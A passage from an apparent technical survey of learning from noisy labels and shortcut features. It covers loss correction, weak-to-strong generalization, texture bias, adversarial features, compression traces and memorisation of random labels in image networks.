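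The ideal predictor would output 0.9 for all four examples, but no choice of two weights does that, so the result does not contradict the calculation for equal flip rates. Neither stopping training early nor capping the total size of the weights prevents the failure. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) points out that the theorem's setting includes the widely used logistic regression and linear support vector machines. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the linear model is at fault, not the convex loss. The theorem also covers only the worst case, because Long and Servedio choose γ to suit the loss and the flip rate, so their proof doesn't show how often real data have this structure.

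### Correcting the loss

If you know the flip rates, you can undo their effect on average. Write *L*₊ for the loss that the model's output would incur if the label were positive and *L*₋ for the loss if it were negative. Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with

- [(1 − *b*)*L*₊ − *aL*₋]/(1 − *a* − *b*) when the recorded label is positive;
- [(1 − *a*)*L*₋ − *bL*₊]/(1 − *a* − *b*) when it is negative.

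In the example of the missed disease, a recorded positive contributes 1.67*L*₊ − 0.67*L*₋ and a recorded negative contributes *L*₋. A true positive keeps its label 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time, so on average it contributes

0.6 × (1.67*L*₊ − 0.67*L*₋) + 0.4*L*₋ = *L*₊,

which is what a clean label would have contributed. The extra weight on recorded positives makes up for the cases hidden among the negatives.

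Given unlimited data, this correction also works on Long and Servedio's dataset, because the corrected loss, averaged over the label flips, equals the clean loss. Their theorem doesn't cover the corrected loss because, on an example labelled positive, it drops below zero and keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, instead of levelling off at zero.

Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler method, which weights mistakes on the two recorded classes differently. This is equivalent to moving the threshold on *p*′ from one half to (1 − *a* + *b*)/2, the value of *p*′ when the true chance is one half. In the missed-disease example, the new threshold is 0.3.

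Dividing by 1 − *a* − *b* makes the corrected loss more variable. As *a* + *b* approaches 1, the recorded label carries almost no information and the amount of data needed grows without limit. The larger practical difficulty is that the formulas require *a* and *b*, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck in using such methods. The recorded labels alone are not enough to determine these rates. For example, a patient with *p*′ = 0.3 might have a true chance of 0.5 if the clinic misses 40% of cases, or 0.3 if it misses none.

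An unknown flip rate can be estimated if flips are equally likely in both directions and some available rule is perfectly accurate. Diochnos explains that the flip rate then equals the lowest achievable rate of disagreement with the recorded labels. Natarajan and colleagues instead tune the flip rates by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping those that do best on held-back data.

### Errors that depend on the input

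So far the chance of an error has depended only on the true class, but in practice some inputs are harder to label than others. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. If blur raises the error rate from 5% to 30% but the image still has one certain answer, the best rule doesn't change, because the correct label is still the more likely one.

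When most labels for a recognisable kind of input are wrong, however, as with the calves labelled as deer, more data make the model more likely to learn the wrong answer. Suppose 80% of calves have the wrong label, and a learner takes the majority label among the calves it has seen. Its chance of getting the right answer is 6% with five calves and about one in a million with 51.

Zhu and colleagues turn this into a general limit. For two classes, they measure how much of the signal survives at each input by the ratio (*p*′ − ½)/(*p* − ½), and set it to zero if the recorded and true labels favour different answers. More data eventually give the right answer wherever the ratio is positive, though slowly if it is small, but cannot remove the error where it is zero. If the ratio is zero for 5% of inputs, ordinary training can end up with five percentage points more error than the best rule. Without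 further assumptions, no method that uses only the recorded labels can guarantee less than 2.5 points. Even achieving 2.5 would require knowing which inputs these are and guessing at random on them. They therefore conclude that ordinary training, which ignores the noise, is close to the best general strategy, because no other method has a much better worst case.

The overall error rate is a poor guide to the size of this problem. About 40% of the labels in one human-annotated image dataset were wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the label annotators were most likely to give was wrong for at most 4% of the images.

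A correction based on the average flip rate doesn't help with the calves either. If calves are a tenth of all cattle and annotators label the adults correctly, then they mislabel 8% of cattle overall. Correcting for *a* = 0.08 lowers the threshold for "cow" from 0.5 to 0.46, but the recorded probability of "cow" for a calf is 0.2, which is still below the threshold. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the corrected loss to flip rates that vary with the input. To use it here, a developer would have to know how often annotators mislabel calves, and a developer who knew that could relabel the calves instead.

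Two results about deliberate tampering also show how much the placement of errors matters. Diochnos shows that when chance selects some of the labels and an adversary decides which of those to flip, learning is no harder than with random flips at the same rate, as long as some available rule is perfectly accurate. Kearns and Li proved a limit on learning when the adversary can replace the selected inputs as well as their labels. Suppose a rare kind of input makes up 5% of the clean data. By replacing 4.8% of all examples with wrongly labelled inputs of this kind, the adversary can make the wrong label as common as the right one for these inputs. No algorithm can then guarantee an error below 5%, because two different rules would have produced the same data.

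### Which errors a student inherits

Labels often come from another model, or from people who know less than the trained model eventually will. Researchers call the labeller the teacher or weak supervisor, and the model trained on its labels the student. A student sometimes outperforms its teacher, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) describe exactly when this happens for a simple kind of student.

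The task is to predict a number, and the loss is the squared error. Let *f* be the correct answer for each input and *f* + *e* the labeller's answer, so *e* is the labeller's error. The student can produce only weighted sums of certain fixed features. Given unlimited labels, it learns whichever weighted sum is closest to the labeller's answers. Now split the error into two parts, *e* = *e*ᵢₙ + *e*ₒᵤₜ. The first part is itself a weighted sum of the student's features, and the second is orthogonal to all of them, meaning that its product with any of them averages zero. Writing ‖·‖² for the average square,

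labeller's error = ‖*e*ᵢₙ‖² + ‖*e*ₒᵤₜ‖²

student's error = *A* + ‖*e*ᵢₙ‖²,

where *A* is the error the student would have with perfect labels. The student therefore inherits the part of the labeller's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. It beats its labeller when ‖*e*ₒᵤₜ‖² is larger than *A*.

Li and Cai give an example in which labellers have the same average error, 5, but their students have errors of 3 and 6. To illustrate with house prices, suppose houses are large or small (*u* = +1 or −1) and have a view or not (*v* = +1 or −1), with all four combinations equally common. The student's records include size but not view. The view affects the true price, so *A* is 2.

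| Labeller's error | Average square | Part the student inherits | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* + 2*v* (mostly about view) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 2*u* + *v* (mostly about size) | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Half of the large houses have a view, so the first labeller's mistakes about views cancel out in the average price the student learns for large houses, but mistakes about size don't.

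If the student could also see the view, *A* would fall to zero, but the student would inherit all of the labeller's error and have an error of 5 with either labeller. With the first labeller, seeing the view makes the student do worse. Annotators who mislabel calves are like the second labeller for any student that can recognise a calf.

Many students also use regularisation, which pulls their predictions towards zero and adds a term to the formula. In Li and Cai's smallest example, the student predicts half the label it is given. If the right answer is 1, it predicts 0.5 when trained on correct labels and 1 when trained by a labeller that always answers 2.

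### Choosing between labellers

To use the identity, you need to know the labellers' errors, which depend on the unknown correct answers. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled inputs cannot make up for this. In their example, each input has three independent features *u*, *z* and *v*, each +1 or −1, and the student can use only *u* and *z*. One labeller answers 2*u* + *z* + *v* and the other −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The correct answer is either ½*u* + *v* or −½*u* − *v*.

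If the truth is ½*u* + *v*, the first labeller's student has an error of 4.25 and the second's has an error of 8.25. If the truth is −½*u* − *v*, the errors swap. The inputs, the labellers' answers and the students' predictions are identical in both cases, so the unlabelled data can't show which student is better. Checking how often the labellers agree doesn't help, because disagreements depend only on how their errors differ, not on the errors they share.

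A modest number of clean labels can settle it. If the two students predict *s*₁ and *s*₂, the difference between their errors is

average of *s*₁² − average of *s*₂² − 2 × average of *f*(*s*₁ − *s*₂).

The first two averages need no labels. The third is estimated by multiplying each clean label by the difference between the students' predictions and taking the mean. In the example this average is +2 or −2, depending on the truth, and 50 clean labels would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.6. With *m* labellers there are at most *m* − 1 independent averages of this kind, so the number of clean labels needed to weight the labellers well depends on the number of labellers and how noisy the labels are, not on the size of the student.

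A developer who has clean labels could also train on them directly. Li and Cai find that weak labellers are still worth using when there are few clean labels relative to the complexity of the target, provided that some combination of the labellers captures most of the target.

These results assume squared loss and a linear learner. A learner is linear if training it on the average of two sets of labels gives the average of the students trained on each set. Fitting a final layer on fixed features is linear if its settings don't depend on the labels. Training all the layers of a network generally isn't, and neither is tuning the settings separately for each labeller. Li and Cai tested the theory only on synthetic data.

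### Students that learn their own features

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a nonlinear student. Each input contains random noise and an easy signal, a hard signal or both. The labeller is a linear network that can learn the easy signal but does no better than chance on inputs with only the hard one. The student is a two-layer network that can use both signals.

The student can become more accurate than the labeller because some inputs contain both signals. The labeller gets these right because of the easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signal from them. On inputs with only the hard signal, the labeller's mistakes depend on random noise, so they form no pattern that the student could learn as a rule. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student reaches almost zero error on new inputs while it still disagrees with some of its training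 labels. In their experiments, continuing to train until the student fitted every label removed the benefit, and its error rose to about the labeller's level.

Fitting every label in this way is memorisation, and it depends on each label staying the same throughout training. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a training method that starts from correct labels and flips a new random selection of them at every step. In a two-layer network trained on data whose useful signal is weak compared with the noise, ordinary gradient descent memorises the noise and is wrong on at least 24% of new inputs, whereas with fresh flips the error can become very small. A wrong label in a dataset stays the same at every step, so it does not prevent memorisation as fresh flips can.

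## Experiments in which features compete

Researchers test whether what has been proved about shortcuts also holds for full-size networks. They build training sets in which two or more features each predict the label, train a network, and test it on inputs where those features predict different labels.

### Joined images

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made each image by stacking two small pictures. In one class, a handwritten zero was above a photograph of a car, and in the other, a handwritten one was above a photograph of a truck, so either half alone was enough to identify the label. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images. Then they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that half no longer indicated the label.

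The networks did no better than guessing when the digits were random. Random photographs did not change the networks' accuracy, and the distribution of their raw outputs stayed almost the same. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn from.

Relying on the digit is reasonable when it is always right, so Shah and colleagues also built a task in which the simple feature was less reliable than the others. Each input was a list of 50 numbers. A single cut-off on one of them gave the right label 95% of the time. The two classes alternated in seven bands along each of the other 49, so a rule based on any one of those needed several cut-offs but was always right. Small networks trained on all 50 numbers scored 94–95% on new examples, and fell to 50% when the experimenters randomised the simple number. Networks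 of the same sizes reached 100% when the simple number was left out of the data. The networks trained with it fitted at least 98% of the training examples. That is more than a cut-off on the simple number could get right, so they had probably memorised some of the exceptions, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did.

Later experiments with joined images gave similar results. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) paired each of ten digits with one of ten kinds of photograph, and the network relied mainly on the digits. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) added a simple patch as a third feature, and the network's predictions followed the patch first, then the digit, then the photograph. In another of its training sets, the digit 1 appeared with both cars and cats, so it could only narrow down the label, but the network still prioritized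 it.

As the earlier analysis of weights suggested, networks in such tests may still learn the complex image and give it almost no influence.

### Predictivity and ease of extraction

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, also examined the networks' internal activity. They made 100,000 pictures of single objects, covering every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained two image networks on subsets in which two of these features predicted the label perfectly. Then they froze each network and trained a linear classifier to identify each feature from the network's internal activity.

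In trained networks, colour was much easier to read than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was easier to read than texture when those two did. Untrained networks, whose weights were still random, showed the same order. Sometimes the less favoured feature was harder to read after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly.

A partly reliable feature had less effect in these pictures. When another feature always matched the label, the partly reliable one usually became no easier to read unless it matched the label at least about 90% of the time.

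Hermann and Lampinen found a stronger effect in a task without pictures. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the second half contained a hard one based on XOR. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the easy one's agreement varied between 50% and 100%. A five-layer network trained on 256 examples could learn the hard feature, and relied on it when the easy one predicted the label poorly. But when the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the network relied on the easy feature, even though the hard one was more accurate.

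The best rule would follow the hard feature whenever the two disagree, because in the weighted vote from the worked example the hard feature would get a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 and the easy one ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4. The network followed the easy feature instead, which made it less accurate even on data like its training data.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* separates the two influences in these experiments, a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily the network can extract it). Each input was a list of 100 numbers that combined a core feature and a shortcut, and multiplying the shortcut by a larger factor made it more available. Even the best classifier makes some use of a shortcut correlated with the core feature, so the researchers defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's.

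When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the more available one. With a shortcut scaled up 64 times relative to the core feature, they relied too much on the shortcut even when it was right only 85% of the time. For wide two-layer networks, the paper derives an approximate rule for which feature the network is more sensitive to, though not by how much. It is the feature with the larger product of scale and class separation, where separation is the distance of the class average from zero in standard deviations. Separation is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the less accurate feature needs only about 1.24 times the scale for the network to be equally sensitive to both.

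The paper also proves that linear networks have no such bias. Puli and colleagues' linear model did have one, probably because it could use noise coordinates to memorise the exceptions. The 100-number inputs had no noise coordinates.

The size of a feature in an image has a similar effect to its scale. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the label. The larger one shape was relative to the other, the more the network relied on it, even when the larger shape was somewhat less predictive. This may be one reason why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. In composite photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background.

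A feature's availability depends on more than its scale or size. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), how a network represents a feature also depends on the feature's position in the input and on whether the network learns it before or after other features.

### Texture and shape

The best-known conflict test is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, each with the shape of one object and the texture of a different one, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary labelled photographs, sorted the images into 16 categories.

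Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time. Among the networks, the share was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

This comparison shows which cue the networks used but not why, because nobody controlled the cues in the training photographs. So Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images gave the label matching the shape 81% of the time. The network design had not changed, so the training data must have caused most of the original reliance on texture.

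They also tested networks that can combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the shape of an object. Out of 1,000 possible labels, these networks' five best guesses included the right one for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10% of repainted ones. Texture therefore predicts the label well in ImageNet. In Hermann and Lampinen's drawings, where shape and texture predicted the label equally well, the same ResNet-50 design favoured shape. Which cue a network favours seems to depend on how the dataset presents the two, rather than on a fixed preference for texture.

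The percentages themselves are less reliable. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the repainted test images don't show both cues clearly. When people named the textures, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shapes. The percentages also depend on which answers are allowed. When convolutional networks could give any ImageNet label, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so shape made up about 16% of the matching answers. When the same networks were restricted to the test's own categories, they named the shape in 20% of the same images and the texture in 30%, which raised shape's share to 40%.

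Kim and colleagues point out that a ratio also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Their replacement test measures shape and texture recognition separately, using images chosen so that people and networks can recognise them. Convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, but the shapes and textures came from different categories, so the results don't directly measure preference.

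*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the conflicting texture from the background of the original test images raised the shape scores of ordinary networks by about as much as training on repainted images did. Part of the score therefore reflects how much of the image the texture fills, which fits the results with circles and squares.

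Two recent studies are consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' finding that a change in training can change which cue a network uses. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Standard encoders relied mostly on texture, but encoders that also learned from language shifted markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) produced shape-based networks with training modelled on the development of human vision. Neither study measured the large vision-language models used in chatbots.

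### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Networks also respond to patterns that, unlike texture, people don't notice. Many adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a network give the wrong answer, depend on these patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks make these mistakes because they use patterns that really do predict the label. Researchers had often treated the mistakes as flaws in the networks or as accidents of limited data.

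"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to each image, with labels *y* of +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst possible small change to every image. Suppose a faint pixel pattern averages 0.1 in pictures of cats, labelled +1, and −0.1 in pictures of dogs, labelled −1. The average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is 0.1, so the pattern is useful. But if an invisible change can shift the pattern by 0.3, the average falls to 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. The pattern then indicates the wrong animal, so it is not robust.

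To find out whether ordinary datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a normal image, such as a dog, and choose a new label, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies the image as a cat.
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat". To a person it is still a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on normal images with correct labels.

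The new labels were either random or set by a fixed rule, which might, for example, label every dog "cat" and every cat "bird". The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal reduced-ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
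| Altered images, labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random labels, the visible animal is unrelated to the label, so the network has little to learn from except the faint patterns. With the fixed rule, the visible animal competes directly with those patterns. If every dog is labelled "cat", the visible dog predicts "cat" perfectly during training, but a network that relied on the visible animal would get every normal test image wrong. Accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the faint patterns often outweighed the visible animal.

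Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the faint patterns. They used a network that resisted adversarial examples because it had trained on them. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until this network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. A new network trained on the rebuilt images, without adversarial examples, was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method.

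The argument also suggests that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another because both have learned the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

The paper drew several published replies, and Ilyas and colleagues discuss some of them. Gabriel Goh found that the small changes also carry a little of the visible kind of information, and that a network can get some accuracy from it when the labels are random. This objection is weaker against the fixed-rule result, because there the visible content favours the wrong answer. Goh also showed that the formal definition of a useful but non-robust feature is too loose, since combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can satisfy it. Ilyas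 and colleagues reply that a network trained on such features would have failed on normal images.

Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are just bugs by constructing ones that do not transfer between networks and that a new network learns nothing useful from. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes, and their experiment shows only that useful but fragile patterns are one cause.

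Later papers question whether these patterns count as features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, that a network should be able to learn good general representations from the patterns alone, and concludes that they do not meet it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot keep them fully separate.

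People may be able to see some of the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images, at least for some methods of making them.

Even with these qualifications, "error" is a poor description of the patterns in the Ilyas experiment. They predict the labels of new photographs, so a network that uses them is not memorising, and the loss does not depend on whether people can see them. If nobody tampers with the images, the patterns still predict the label, so by the distribution-shift definition they are not shortcuts either. They do cause failures when an attacker can change the input, and they make a network's decisions harder to explain, because an explanation that mentions only what people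 can see leaves out some of what the network used.

### Compression and camera traces

File compression and camera settings also leave traces that people rarely notice, but researchers know what causes these traces and can control some of them. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 trained image encoders. They recompressed ImageNet photographs with one of six JPEG settings and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from an encoder's output. The classifier was more than 80% accurate with some encoders, compared with 17% for guessing.

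They then linked the compression to the class. The program classified each test image by finding the most similar images in a labelled reference set. In one arrangement, reference images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image, and all others had a different one. In the opposite arrangement, only the wrong classes had the matching setting. Accuracy differed substantially between the two for some encoders, especially those trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP. When the settings were random, accuracy was only slightly lower than when all the images had the same setting, so the loss of accuracy came from the link to the class rather than the compression itself.

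Cameras had a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one photograph to search for the other. An encoder could be almost always right when the distracting photographs came from the other type of camera, but its accuracy could fall below 85% when they came from the same type as the search image.

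Ramos and colleagues linked compression to class only in the reference images, after the encoders were trained, so they could not say why the encoders recorded these traces. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, linked compression to class in the training data. They assigned each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes one of 22 JPEG settings, so that a setting could narrow an image's class to about 45 possibilities. Across versions of the training set, they varied the share of images with their class's setting from 0% to 100% and gave the rest a random setting.

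As the link grew stronger, networks trained on these sets carried more information about compression and classified ordinary test images less accurately. But their accuracy rose on test images with the same planted link, so a test on held-back data would have made the shortcut look like an improvement. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, although the experimenters had planted only JPEG settings. The training sets differed only in the strength of the link, so the link caused these changes.

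Experiments with planted cues don't measure how common or strong such links are in ordinary data, so Stojnić and colleagues also measured the existing links, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association between JPEG setting and class was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. In the planted sets, it was about equal to the share of images with their class's setting, so it was about 0.8 when that share was 80%.

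The link between JPEG settings and classes in the original ImageNet is weak, but it may still affect networks trained on it. JPEG settings were easier to recover from a network trained on the original ImageNet than from one trained after the experimenters removed the link. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original images changed by 2.7 percentage points when the JPEG setting matched the wrong classes instead of the right one.

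In captioned pictures collected from the web, subject matter is also linked to camera settings. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. When Stojnić and colleagues selected training images to strengthen or weaken such links, the encoders' sensitivity to the camera generally rose or fell accordingly. These measurements cover only compression and camera settings, not how often other cues, such as backgrounds or watermarks, accompany a label.

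## Experiments with labels known to be wrong

Researchers can replace correct labels in a training set with wrong ones, train a network on that set, and test it on new examples with correct labels. The wrong labels may be random or may be mistakes made by a weaker model.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten classes. They trained several networks on these labels without changing the training settings.

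| Network | Training accuracy, correct labels | Test accuracy, correct labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks fitted the random training labels, even though those labels contain no information about new images. No method could therefore do better on the test images than the 10% accuracy of guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Random labels took longer to fit than correct ones, but only by a small constant factor.

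High training accuracy is therefore no evidence that a network has found a rule. The experiment also undermined a common explanation, that networks do well on new data because they can express only fairly simple rules. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, a network limited in that way would have had high training error on random labels. Regularisation doesn't explain why networks do well on new data either. Without it, the first network in the table still reached about 86% accuracy on new images, and adding random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised that only to 89%.

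### Patterns before exceptions

A network that can memorise random labels may still learn rules from correct ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for differences between the two kinds of training. They trained a small network for one pass through the data from 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples consistently right or consistently wrong. When they replaced the images with random noise, the examples differed no more than expected by chance. If networks memorised real images one at a time, there would be no reason for some to be so much easier than others. Enlarging the training set also slowed training more when the data contained noise, because the network has to memorise each new noisy example.

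When only some of the labels are wrong, networks learn the shared patterns before they memorise the exceptions. Accuracy on new examples rises at first, then falls as the network fits the wrong labels.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 cat photographs, chosen at random, are labelled "dog". At first the model gives each photograph a 50% probability of "cat", so every prediction error is 0.5. On a feature that all the cats share, 800 examples push towards "cat" and 200 push towards "dog", for a net push of 300 (800 × 0.5 − 200 × 0.5). A detail that appears in only one mislabelled photograph gets a push of 0.5. The model's weight on the shared feature therefore grows much faster, until the model gives an 80% probability of "cat" and the pushes cancel (800 × 0.2 = 200 × 0.8). Each mislabelled photograph still has an error of 0.8, and the model can reduce it only by using that photograph's own details.

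Theory for deep linear networks, which are simpler than real networks, gives the same order. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), deep linear networks learn the strongest links between inputs and outputs first and fit the noise late in training.

### Many wrong labels for each correct one

Zhang and colleagues also tried corrupting only some of the labels, and test accuracy fell steadily as the corrupted share grew. In that design, more wrong labels mean fewer correct ones. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated these two changes by keeping all the correct labels and adding wrong ones.

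A convolutional network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still classified 91% of new handwritten digits correctly. Because some random labels are correct by chance, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with ten random labels per correct one reached 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, a network's top five predictions included the right answer for 70% of images.

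This tolerance requires a lot of data. A network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The experimenters also reused each image many times with different labels, which could have made memorisation harder because no single label fits all the copies. But a smaller test that used new images for the wrong labels gave almost the same results.

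Rolnick and colleagues also tested unevenly spread errors, making some wrong classes more common than others, with 20 wrong labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to the evenly spread case until the most common wrong class was about as likely as the correct one. This matches the theoretical condition that the correct label must remain the most likely one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with evenly spread errors and unlimited data, certain deep networks reach the best possible classification rule as long as that condition holds.

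Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replaced every label with a random *wrong* class. Test accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 0.5%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. A picture of a 7 could have any label except "7", so the best prediction for it rules out 7. The network had therefore learned something about the true class, and this led it to give wrong answers.

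### What the inner layers keep

Recent experiments suggest that a network can retain much of what it learned before memorising wrong labels. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained several kinds of image network on data with 20% to 80% of the labels reshuffled, in most cases until the networks fitted nearly all the labels. They then built a simple classifier on each layer's activity. For each class, the classifier finds the main directions in which the activity varies across the training images with that label. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions best fit the activity that image produces.

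This classifier uses the same corrupted labels as the network, so it has no extra information about the right answers. But for most of the networks, the classifier on at least one layer was more accurate on new images than the network itself. Early in training, the accuracy of both usually rose. After the peak, the network's accuracy fell sharply, while the classifier's accuracy on the best layers fell less and then levelled off. Ketha and Ramaswamy also used a linear version of the classifier to edit the weights of the network's final layer, and in many cases this made the network more accurate without further training.

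Some of the information may not come from training. The classifier did better than chance even on networks with random initial weights. On the early layers of a ResNet-18 with many corrupted labels, it did better before the network was trained than the network itself ever did. In those layers, it was probably using structure already present in the images.

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*. They compared layers by checking whether images that are close together in one layer are also close together in another. In large networks, moderate label noise barely changed the hidden layers, and most of the damage was in the last layer. When all the labels were random, the hidden layers became less informative than those of an untrained network.

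*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), however, found that training on random labels can either help or hurt when the network later trains on other images. The benefit comes from the weights aligning with the main directions of variation in the images, which a network can learn whatever the labels are.

### When memorisation sets in

Baygorrea and Gomes measured memorisation as how much a network's answer reveals about the recorded label once you know the true class. On the training images, it rose as the network fitted the wrong labels. On new images with newly drawn wrong labels, it stayed near zero, because memorising one set of random errors doesn't help predict another.

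This measure needs the true labels, which developers usually don't have. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, propose a sign of memorisation that doesn't need them. For each training example, they calculated how that example alone would change the last layer's weights. They then used the effective rank to measure how many directions these changes spread over. The effective rank is e^(−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ), where *p*ₖ is the share of the variation in direction *k*, and it equals 10 when the variation is spread equally over ten directions.

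The effective rank rose while networks memorised wrong labels, then fell. It peaked at about 29 with clean labels and 97 with 60% of labels wrong. In a ResNet-18 trained with half the labels wrong, about 95 of the 100 examples that contributed most to the peak were mislabelled. Correctly labelled examples with a high loss contributed far less, so the peak was not simply due to hard images. Mistakes by real annotators produced a similar pattern.

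In several settings, the rank began to rise before test accuracy fell. However, Bathula and Joshi defined the start of the rise as the point where the rank had made 20% of its eventual increase, and that point can be identified only after training has finished.

Networks also memorise when the labels are correct. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image network on ImageNet's usual labels and also gave each image a random label. One extra layer learned to predict the random labels from the network's internal activity, without affecting the rest of the network. By the end of training it got about 70% of them right. The same layer could not fit them when the network's weights were still random, so the internal activity had come to identify individual images during training.

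Penalising this kind of memorisation raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points but lowered it on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset contains too few examples of some kinds of input. If only one training picture shows an unusual kind of chair, memorising that picture may be the only way for the model to recognise other chairs of that kind.

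### Early stopping

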